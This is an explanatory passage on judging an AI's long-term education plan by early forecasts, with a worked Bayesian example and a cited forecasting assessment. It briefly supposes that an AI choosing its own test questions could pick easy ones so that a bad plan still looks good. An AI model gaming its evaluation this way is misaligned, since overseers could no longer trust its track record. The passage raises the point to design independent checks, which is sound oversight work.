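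Scoring still involves judgement. In the original assessment, the estimated pace ranged from 58% to 84% depending on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the individual predictions. They were also openly grading their own work. For the school plan, the committee should decide how to combine the scores before the plan starts, and someone other than the AI should collect the data.

A successful prediction is stronger evidence that a plan is good when a bad plan would have been less likely to meet it. Suppose a good plan would meet each early prediction 80% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time, independently. If the committee initially gave the plan a 50% chance of being good, and the plan then met five predictions out of five, that chance would rise to 81%. But if the plan's faults appear only after year 20, a bad plan would meet the early predictions as often as a good one, and the chance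 would stay at 50% after five successes.

The committee should therefore write the questions itself, or ask a rival model to write them, because an AI that chose its own could pick ones it would get right whether or not its plan was good, such as whether most six-year-olds will still be at school when they are nine. The questions should ask about early signs that would differ between a good plan and a bad one. If the AI expects apprentices to earn more at forty because they will keep learning new skills, the committee can ask how many will take further courses within five years of qualifying. A low number would count against the forecast long before anyone turned forty.
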